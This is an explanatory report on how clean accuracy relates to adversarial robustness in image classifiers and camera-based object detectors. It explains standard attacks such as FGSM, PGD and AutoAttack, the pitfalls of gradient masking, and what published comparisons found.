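# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in vision models, with camera-based 3D detection as a test case

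## What clean accuracy and adversarial robustness measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "lorry". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure compares the network's answers on labelled pictures with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers then test the trained network on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled pictures not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered pictures that the network labels correctly. The most common benchmarks are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

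A model with high clean accuracy can still fail when a picture is changed slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for small changes that would make a network misclassify pictures it had classified correctly. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named these pictures adversarial examples. The change is an adversarial perturbation, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone applies one.

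It matters a great deal whether engineers can infer anything about a model's robustness from a good clean score, for example when a car's cameras feed a 3D object detector, a model that locates vehicles and pedestrians in space. Published answers differ, partly because the studies measured different things.

### Two averages

Let x₁ … xₙ be the test pictures, y₁ … yₙ their correct labels, and f(x) the label that the model gives to picture x. Then

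clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy puts an attacker into the same formula:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ] : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here δ is a change to the picture, with one number for each pixel value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those numbers in absolute value. The budget ε limits how much any single pixel value can change. Because of the "min", a picture counts as correct only if the label stays right under every change within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so these budgets allow shifts of up to eight and four levels. They are meant to be small enough that no allowed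 change alters what the picture shows. Some studies instead limit the overall Euclidean size of the change (the ℓ₂ norm), and scores under one kind of limit can't be converted into scores under the other.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The budget always includes δ = 0, which leaves the picture unchanged, so a picture the model already gets wrong counts as a failure in both sums, while one it gets right may still fail in the second. Robust accuracy also never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The two accuracies are equal at ε = 0.

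Clean accuracy is an average that a few thousand pictures estimate well. So is accuracy on common corruptions such as blur or fog, which are not chosen to fool the model. Robust accuracy instead depends on the worst case around each picture, which random sampling is bad at finding. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it at once.

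Carlini and colleagues also insist on a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They concede that the per-pixel budget is an artificial threat model. Real attackers have no reason to stay within it, and a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture. They defend the budget on the grounds that a model that fails within these tight limits will almost certainly also fail against attackers with more freedom.

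### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear model has this weakness if its input is large enough. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. Adding a change η to the input moves the score by w·η. If each value may move by at most ε, the attacker does best by raising every value whose weight is positive and lowering every value whose weight is negative, each by the full ε. These changes all move the score in the same direction, by a total of ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift in the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each value stays the same.

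A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. If these values are on a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight has size 0.01, and each value can change by 1/255 (one level out of 255), the score can change by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. For a yes-or-no classifier that turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, that is enough to go from 95% confidence in the right answer to 95% confidence in the wrong one, and nobody could see the difference in the picture.

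Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because their contributions tend to cancel and the expected shift is zero. If every weight in the example has size 0.01, a random pattern typically moves the score by ε·m·√n, about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times less than the chosen pattern. Szegedy and colleagues saw this contrast in real networks. On one small MNIST network, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale from 0 to 1) produced errors on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 produced none.

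The argument is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits. It is less clear whether the same argument explains why deep networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers make these networks behave nearly linearly so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise directly. In the networks it examined, a picture and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the function, and the function bent more often along the attack direction than along random directions. The linear example is best taken as proof that small changes can add up, and it leaves open the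 cause in deep networks.

### Gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

To attack a real network, an attacker needs an equivalent of the weights' signs and can get it from the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and the same calculation can be applied to pixels. An attack that uses the model's own gradients is called a white-box attack because it requires full access to the model.

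The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L )

The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to every pixel value, and shifts each value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a final clipping step that keeps the values between 0 and 255. For logistic regression, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss more. For a deep network, another change might, because the gradient may be quite different a short distance from the original picture.

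*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore made repeated small steps the standard. Its attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget around the picture. It takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, then projects the result by moving any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range. It then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats. One step is x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L) ), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The attacker can repeat the procedure from other random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

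The scores of a single CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. They had hardened the network by adversarial training, which uses inputs that are attacked during training. Every attack uses a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
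| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row, but its "robust accuracy" ranges from 45.8% to 86.0%. The number of restarts also affects the result. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, increasing the attack from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered the accuracy of another hardened network from 93.2% to 89.3%.

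Mądry and colleagues had reason to think that PGD came close to the true worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

That conjecture has held up for some networks and failed badly for others. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the failures to the fixed step size and the loss used in the usual PGD attack. The gradient of the standard loss, cross-entropy, shrinks as the probability p of the correct class approaches 1. When p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the difference to zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stays where it started. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant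 causes this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy that had 79.67% accuracy under an attack with this loss. Their full set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

AutoAttack is a sequence of four attacks that need no tuning. The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them at set checkpoints if the loss is no longer rising well, each time restarting from the best point so far. The second uses the same search with a different loss, which divides the gap between the leading class scores by another gap between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. It targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the picture that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and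 keeps those that help. A picture counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For a network from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

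### Patches and transfer

An attacker can add a patch to a scene with only a printer, whereas making an invisible change to the whole picture requires control of the camera's output. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a visible pattern, confined to one region, that makes a classifier output a class of the attacker's choice regardless of the rest of the scene. The attacker adjusts the pattern's pixel values by gradient steps, as in PGD, but optimises the average effect over many pictures, positions and transformations instead of the effect on one picture. The finished patch then works in scenes that the attacker has never seen. The patch is limited in area, but its colours may be anything. Scores under a patch and under a change of 8/255 measure robustness to different attacks, and a model may rank high on one and low on the other. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object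 Detection* (Xie, Li and Xie, 2023) used both kinds of attack.

Both methods, as described so far, use the target model's gradients. An attacker without access to them can query the model and watch its outputs, as Square Attack does, or attack another model and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues discovered this effect, called transfer, in the work that introduced adversarial examples. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained one network on each, and built adversarial examples against the first network. These examples caused an error rate of 5.9% on the second network, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not come from quirks of one training set.

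Transferred perturbations are weaker than direct attacks, as the last two rows of the table show. The hardened network lost only 1.3 points when tested with perturbations from a copy trained on clean images. A transfer score also depends on the source model. If two networks are tested with perturbations from a third, the one that more closely resembles the third will tend to look worse, regardless of its own worst-case performance.

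### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack on a picture proves that the picture should not count toward robust accuracy, but a failed attack is inconclusive because a better search might have succeeded. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it can be far above it. Computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of any useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently as networks grow. Certification methods provide lower bounds by proving that no allowed change can alter the network's label for a given picture, but these bounds are often very pessimistic for networks that were not trained for certification.

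The gap becomes dangerous under gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but following the model's gradients does not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that year, all of them presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defenders had set.

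Some of those defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the picture before classification. The attackers ran the filter as usual in the forward pass but treated it as leaving the picture unchanged in the backward pass, which gave a slightly wrong gradient that was still good enough for the attack. Other defences added randomness, which changed the gradient from run to run, so the attackers averaged over many random draws. A third group ran an inner optimisation loop on every picture, which made gradients vanish or explode, so the attackers rewrote the problem in other variables. RobustBench excludes all three designs from its leaderboard because standard attacks can seriously overestimate their robustness.

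Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero. A CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests shows the second sign. Its clean accuracy was 93.52%. The cross-entropy version of their attack left it at 89.48%, the highest score of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 35.82%, and the version of their attack with the alternative loss reduced it to zero. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case of masking, although researchers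 had begun to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound.

Masking can change how models rank because it inflates measured robustness by a point or two for some models and by ninety for others. If every attack overstated robustness by ten points, the ranking would stay the same.

### Three meanings of "more robust"

Suppose model A scores 80% on clean images and 20% under attack, and model B scores 60% and 18%. A is more robust by adversarial score, which is the performance on attacked images. B is more robust by retained share, which is the adversarial score divided by the clean score, because it keeps 30% of its performance and A keeps 25%. Both comparisons are valid. Someone choosing a model to run under attack would prefer A because it is right slightly more often, while retained share is more useful for comparing how well each design preserves what it has learned.

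The adversarial score and the retained share are both biased measures. The adversarial score equals the clean score multiplied by the retained share, so models with higher clean scores would tend to have higher adversarial scores even if the retained share were unrelated to clean accuracy. The retained share removes that effect but can make poor models look robust. A program that answers "cat" to every picture scores 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, and keeps that entire score under any attack.

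*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports an attack's success rate only on pictures that the model classifies correctly before the attack. When any wrong label counts as a success, this rate is one minus the retained share, so a reader who takes it as a measure of adversarial score will misread the ranking.

The third measure is how large a change the attacker needs. Szegedy and colleagues originally looked for the smallest r for which the model gives x + r a chosen wrong label, with all pixel values staying in their valid range. The mean or median of these distances over the test pictures does not depend on a choice of ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of pictures that are correct to begin with and whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Robust accuracy at one budget is therefore a single point on a curve, and the curves of two models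 can cross. Suppose that the 20% and 18% above come from a budget of 8/255, and that the pictures A loses all fail at 1/255 while those B loses fail only at 6/255. At 4/255, A would still score 20%, but B would score 60%, and B's median smallest perturbation would be six times as large as A's.

In practice, this measure also depends on the search, since an attack that misses the smallest perturbation gives too large a value. Su and colleagues found a related problem when they compared success rates with distances. One setting of a standard attack requires the wrong class to win by a fixed margin in the network's raw scores. With a large margin, the attack's success rate on a small network called MobileNet-0.50-160 was near zero, so the network appeared almost immune. But measured by the size of the smallest perturbation, it was among the most vulnerable of their 18 networks. Raw scores span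 different ranges in different networks, and the fixed margin was hard to reach on this one.

### What it means for clean accuracy to "predict" robustness

Take a stated set of models, rank them by clean score, rank them again by a measure of robustness, and ask how far the two orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement as

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, n is the number of models, and no two models tie. It is +1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if knowing one order is no help in guessing the other. In this sense clean accuracy "predicts" robustness if ρ is well above zero. The claim concerns comparisons among those models. It does not imply that making one of them more accurate would make it more robust. With few models it is also a fragile claim: two random orders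 of five models agree perfectly once in 120 times.

The choice of attack alone can determine whether more accurate networks appear more or less robust. For the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and the robust accuracy reported in the original papers works out at +0.29, but it is −0.36 with AutoAttack's figures for the same networks.

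The correlation of −0.36 combines two groups of networks with opposite trends. The correlation is +0.71 among the 16 networks whose reported score fell by less than six points under AutoAttack (one rose marginally), and −0.73 among the nine whose score fell by more than eleven. On average, the nine have higher clean accuracy (90.5% against 85.4%) and half the robust accuracy (23.1% against 46.5%), which makes the pooled correlation negative. Because the grouping uses the AutoAttack scores, the two correlations illustrate the effect pooling can have but are not evidence about classifiers in general.

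Pooling ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones shows the same effect more clearly. In an invented example, three ordinary networks have clean accuracies of 94, 95 and 96% and robust accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3%, while three adversarially trained ones have clean accuracies of 84, 87 and 90% and robust accuracies of 45, 50 and 55%. The correlation is +1 within each group but −0.54 over all six networks. Real models show a similar gap between the groups. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Ordinary networks have next to no robust accuracy at such budgets; Su and colleagues describe repeated gradient attacks as fooling them in more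 than 99% of cases. A correlation over a mixed set therefore mostly reflects which models had adversarial training. Because the leaderboard contains no ordinary models, a correlation over it alone can't be applied to them.

The budget ε also affects the correlation ρ, and at its extremes it determines the result regardless of the models. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is clean accuracy, so ρ is exactly +1. Mądry and colleagues note that at half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the pictures apart. Well below that budget, ordinary models already have robust accuracies just above zero. On a test set of 1,000 pictures, scores of 0.1% and 0.3% differ by only two pictures, and the order of the models can change with the attack's random starting points. A correlation near zero then reflects a test too hard to separate the models, but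 it is easily mistaken for evidence that clean accuracy and robustness are unrelated. Using a smaller budget or ranking models by the size of the smallest perturbations that fool them separates them again.

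## What comparisons of image classifiers and two-dimensional detectors found

### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

In 2018, Su and colleagues made the first large comparison of classifiers trained only on clean images, covering 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% for MobileNet-0.25-128, a tiny network designed for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet, a network designed by automated search. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the dominant approach to image classification, had 56.9%.

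The study used 1,000 random images and, for each network, excluded the images that network misclassified. Iterative attacks fooled every network on nearly all the remaining images, so success rates could not show which networks were more robust. In this study, a "robust" network is therefore one that is fooled only by a large change to the image.

The researchers measured the size of a perturbation in two ways. For the largest change to any pixel value, they ran FGSM repeatedly in small steps and searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. For Euclidean size, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises ‖x − x₀‖² + λ·g(x), where x is the altered picture, x₀ is the original, and g is a penalty that falls as the raw score of the attacker's chosen class approaches that of the leading class. The attacker also searches for the best λ. In the main comparison, the chosen class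 was a random wrong one, which generally takes a larger change to reach than the nearest wrong class.

Another measure, CLEVER, estimates robustness without running an attack. It samples gradients around a picture, uses extreme value statistics to estimate how steeply the gap between two class scores can fall there, and divides the gap by that steepness. The result is an estimated lower bound on the Euclidean change an attacker needs. The bound is not guaranteed to hold, because the samples may miss the steepest point. Su and colleagues computed CLEVER for 100 pictures.

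All three measures gave the same picture: along the line they fitted, more accurate networks needed smaller changes. For the per-pixel limit the line is

smallest change = 0.029 · ln(classification error) + 0.062

with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. AlexNet's error of 43.1% gives 0.038, or nearly ten levels out of 255. NASNet's error of 17.3% gives 0.011, or about three levels. Each halving of the error costs 0.020.

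The slope of this line can't show that accuracy and robustness conflicted across all 18 networks, because Su and colleagues fitted it only to the six on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beat them on both accuracy and robustness. Such a frontier always slopes downward, because a network that was both less accurate and less robust than another would not be on it. The fit therefore describes the best compromises available in 2018. The line also can't be extended far, since it reaches zero robustness at an accuracy of 88.2%, which the best ImageNet networks have since passed. The corresponding lines for Euclidean size and CLEVER reach zero at 85.2% and 93.4%.

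Some networks off the frontier had both low accuracy and low robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 was among the most vulnerable, with an accuracy of only 59.1%, and MobileNet-0.25-128 was both less accurate and less robust than AlexNet. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks took slightly larger per-pixel changes to fool and were generally more accurate. The trade-off therefore appears mostly between families, while within a family the relation between accuracy and robustness is flat or mildly positive. Family also mattered more than size. AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 both have about 60 million weights, yet AlexNet was the most robust network tested.

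Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly and found the same trend. The trend therefore can't be explained by more accurate networks being judged on more pictures, including hard ones that weaker networks got wrong. Those hard pictures may lie close to a decision boundary, which could make a more accurate network look fragile.

They also tested each network on the adversarial examples made for every other network, 306 pairs in all. Under an iterated attack, examples transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths, and likewise among DenseNets and among VGG networks (an early family of plain convolutional designs). Examples often transferred much less well to other families, except those made for VGG networks, which fooled networks in every family.

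### Nine thousand searched networks

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) found a strong positive relation between clean and adversarial accuracy. Their networks came from neural architecture search, in which a controller program proposes a design, trains it briefly and uses its score to choose the next one. The score was accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under FGSM at a budget of 8/255.

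The search produced 9,360 networks. Each was trained only briefly, for ten epochs (passes through the training set) on 25,000 images, with one-step adversarial perturbations applied to half of every batch. Across these networks, adversarial accuracy rose with clean accuracy and depended only weakly on the number of weights. Cubuk and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers found larger networks more robust simply because those networks were also more accurate.

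Among a very large group of networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy still varied by up to 22 percentage points. A handful of outliers account for this wide range. The standard deviation was 2.6 points, so most of the networks were within a few points of one another.

The search was meant to find the outliers. Cubuk and colleagues enlarged the best design, trained it fully, and compared it with a design from an ordinary search that had rewarded clean accuracy. After the same adversarial training, both reached 95.1% accuracy on clean test images, but the first was more robust and had 2.3 million weights, compared with 4.9 million for the other. A second search, which used PGD examples in training, led to a network with 93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues had nearly the same accuracy,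 50.0%, under an attack of the same size and length, but its clean accuracy was 5.9 points lower, at 87.3%.

The study's weak point is that its 9,360 scores come from FGSM, a one-step attack. A network trained on one-step examples can learn to mask its gradients, so that it resists FGSM while remaining easy to fool with other attacks. Differences in masking may account for some of the correlation and the 22-point spread, but it's impossible to tell how much without a PGD score for each network.

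### How both findings can hold

Su and colleagues measured distances only on correctly classified pictures, so higher clean accuracy did not in itself improve a network's result. Cubuk and colleagues used the adversarial score, which tends to rise with clean accuracy, and the clean accuracy of their half-trained networks varied widely. They also trained their networks on batches in which about half the pictures had been attacked, whereas the networks in Su and colleagues' study were trained without attacked pictures.

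A second part of Cubuk and colleagues' work helps to explain how the budget enters. Let Δ be the gap between a network's highest and second-highest raw scores on a picture. A small attack of size ε closes the gap at some rate s, so the label changes once s·ε reaches Δ. The share of pictures lost is then the share with Δ ≤ s·ε. If gaps near zero are about equally common at every size, with density c, that share is

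pictures lost ≈ c · s · ε

and losses grow in proportion to the budget. Cubuk and colleagues observed nearly this. Under FGSM and PGD, losses grew as a power of ε with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3, for linear models, deep networks, adversarially trained networks and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The derivation treats a network's raw scores as independent of one another, which they are not, and it replaces s by an average over the dataset. It holds only for small budgets, on ImageNet below about 0.2 of one level out of 255.

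Within those limits, adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy minus c·s·ε. When the budget ε is tiny, the first term dominates, so networks with higher clean accuracy also have higher adversarial accuracy. As the budget grows, the ranking depends increasingly on how many near-ties a network has (c) and how steeply its scores change (s), neither of which includes clean accuracy. Su and colleagues' distances are roughly Δ/s, the gap divided by the steepness, so they reflect only the second term.

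Assessments of NASNet's robustness vary widely. Of the networks on Su and colleagues' frontier, it is the easiest to fool. But when Cubuk and colleagues attacked a version of it using FGSM with a budget of 0.2/255, it lost less accuracy than two adversarially trained Inception networks. At larger budgets, the adversarially trained networks were much more robust.

### Transformers and large pretrained encoders

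Since 2020, many vision models have used transformers instead of convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, so each feature in its early layers depends on a small area. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and uses attention to update each patch's features with information from all the others. Early comparisons reported that transformers were much harder to attack than convolutional networks.

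Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons used networks of different sizes trained in different ways. They compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size and gave both the same kind of adversarial training. The ResNet was less robust at first, but caught up when they replaced its activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, with the smoother one that transformers use. Against adversarial patches, training the ResNet with the transformer's stronger data augmentation closed the gap. The transformer still did better on images from unfamiliar sources, but this is a different property from adversarial robustness. In comparisons that don't control for training, including the one across Su and colleagues' model families, some differences attributed to architecture may therefore be due to training.

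Evidence on newer models is limited. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) tested attacks on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 198 million weights that borrows design choices from transformers. The network classified every clean picture correctly on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, its accuracy was 89.4% under FGSM and 8.4% under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 25 levels out of 255, more than six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so the near-total failure under PGD is unsurprising.

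They also tested ImageBind, an encoder released in 2023 that turns pictures, text, sound and other inputs into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. A simple classifier using these embeddings correctly classified all the clean pictures and 74.8% of pictures perturbed by a PGD attack on ConvNeXt. Because the attack used ConvNeXt's gradients, accuracy would probably be far lower under a direct attack on ImageBind. These tests confirm that models can fail seriously despite large-scale pretraining and perfect clean scores. They covered only two models, tested in different ways, so they can't show whether today's more accurate encoders are also more robust.

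The question matters beyond classification because most object detectors reuse an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, called the backbone, and add modules that find and label objects in its features.

### What an attack can do to a detector

A two-dimensional detector returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence. An attacker can make it miss a real object by lowering the confidence there, report an object on empty background, assign an object the wrong class, or shift a box until it no longer fits. A relabelled or badly shifted box lowers the score in two ways, because it counts as a false detection and the real object counts as missed.

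Under the standard score, a detection is correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision summarises, for one class, what share of detections are correct and what share of objects the detector finds as the confidence threshold varies. The mean over all classes is called mAP. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5. The score for COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes of everyday objects, is averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tightly fitting boxes score higher.

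Detectors learn by reducing a classification loss and a box-position loss together, and an attacker can raise either or both. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, compared these options using 20 steps of PGD. On COCO, an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN detector had an AP50 of 49.3 on clean images. With perturbations of up to 4/255, its AP50 fell to 40.5 when the attack targeted box positions and 25.5 when it targeted class scores. Errors under the class-score attack were mostly missed objects and detections on background, with much less from confusion between classes or badly placed boxes.

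### Ordinary detectors under attack

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the largest comparison, tests 61 detectors under PGD and BIM, a similar attack that starts from the clean image instead of a random point. It scores each detector by its worst mAP under these attacks, which is an adversarial score as this report uses the term.

The paper is not quite consistent about whether detectors with higher clean mAP also had higher adversarial mAP. Its analysis of the COCO results describes a weak positive correlation, but its conclusion from the same plots and its summary of findings report no correlation. Either way, clean mAP was a poor predictor of adversarial mAP. The detectors that did well on both, such as DINO and GLIP, did so only with large backbones. Detectors built on attention-based object queries, a recent design, had the highest clean mAP, but apart from a few with large transformer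 backbones, they resisted attack no better than older designs. One single-stage detector was among the more robust with one backbone and among the least robust with another. Transformer backbones had only a marginal advantage over convolutional ones under attack.

The comparison's adversarial tests leave out Co-DETR, one of the best detectors on clean images, because testing it required too much computation. Leaving out high-scoring detectors narrows the range of clean mAP, which can weaken a correlation. The tests also used general-purpose attacks, and attacks designed for particular detectors might change the ranking.

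Results from the same project on semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, suggest another reason to be cautious about a finding of no correlation. Under per-pixel attacks at 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, and no correlation with clean performance was visible. Under attacks limited in Euclidean size, which left some performance to compare, the correlation was strong and positive. Mask2Former had seemed slightly more robust than the other models under 20 steps of PGD, but with 40 steps and a budget of only 2/255, its score fell to 0.35%, below the 3.8% of a model it had appeared to beat.

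Li and colleagues' ordinary detectors also fell to near zero under attack. On the smaller PASCAL VOC benchmark, at 8/255, the class attack reduced Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 80.4 to 0.1 and that of SSD, an older detector, from 76.2 to 1.3. On COCO they tested Faster R-CNN, FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. Ranking these three by AP50 gives exactly opposite orders on clean and attacked pictures (a rank correlation of −1), but ranking them by the COCO average gives the same order (+1), even though the detectors and the attack are identical. The clean scores differ by less than 1.5 points and the attacked scores are all below 1.5, so neither correlation is evidence about detectors in general.

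### Adversarially trained detectors

Adversarially trained detectors no longer score near zero under attack, and the relation between clean accuracy and robustness is clearer among them. Li and colleagues trained the three COCO detectors from different starting points. In the table, "hardened" means that the backbone was adversarially trained on ImageNet before it was built into the detector. Each entry gives AP50 on clean images, then AP50 under the class attack at 4/255.

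| Detector training | Backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 62.2 → 0.1 | 60.9 → 1.4 | 61.9 → 0.2 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-50 | 41.2 → 18.6 | 35.6 → 17.7 | 44.8 → 18.4 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-50, hardened | 49.3 → 25.5 | 46.6 → 25.2 | 49.1 → 27.7 |
| Adversarial | ConvNeXt-T, hardened | 55.4 → 32.4 | 53.8 → 31.7 | 52.0 → 32.0 |

Across the nine adversarially trained detectors, the rank correlation between clean and attacked AP50 is +0.95. The three ordinary detectors have the highest clean scores and the lowest attacked scores, so including them changes the correlation to −0.18. Choosing a detector by clean score alone would therefore select one that fails almost completely under attack.

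Differences between detector designs explain little of even the +0.95 correlation. Within any one row of adversarially trained detectors, attacked scores differ by at most 2.5 points, while moving down a row adds between four and ten. A better backbone raises both clean and attacked scores, which accounts for most of the correlation. ConvNeXt-T has about as many weights as ResNet-50, but after adversarial training it was the more robust ImageNet classifier, with 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 36.4%. All three detectors were also more robust with ConvNeXt-T.

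A hardened backbone helps only if later training preserves what it has learned. On PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN with a hardened backbone reached an AP50 of 54.2 on clean images and 21.2 under attack when the backbone was trained at the full learning rate, compared with 69.7 and 32.2 at a tenth of that rate. Longer adversarial training from an ordinary backbone improved robustness slightly but never matched the robustness gained by starting from a hardened one.

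Li and colleagues also retested earlier defences, and one of them, AARD, failed. Its originally reported AP50 under the class attack was 41.5, but that evaluation used PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. With steps a quarter as large and the same budget, AP50 fell to 0.7, lower than for an undefended detector. AARD relies on a component that recognises attacked images, but this component recognised only large perturbations, so a series of small steps evaded it. AARD's clean AP50 was 75.4, about 20 points higher than that of the other adversarially trained versions of the same detector, so it would have seemed to gain robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

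Adversarial examples made for one detector also did more harm to other detectors with the same backbone than to detectors with a different one, even though the detection modules have about as many weights as the backbone. Su and colleagues saw a similar pattern within families of classifiers. Li and colleagues then shifted computation to the backbone by adding layers to ConvNeXt-T and shrinking the detection modules. All three detectors gained about one point of AP50 on clean images and between 0.8 and 1.6 points under the class attack.

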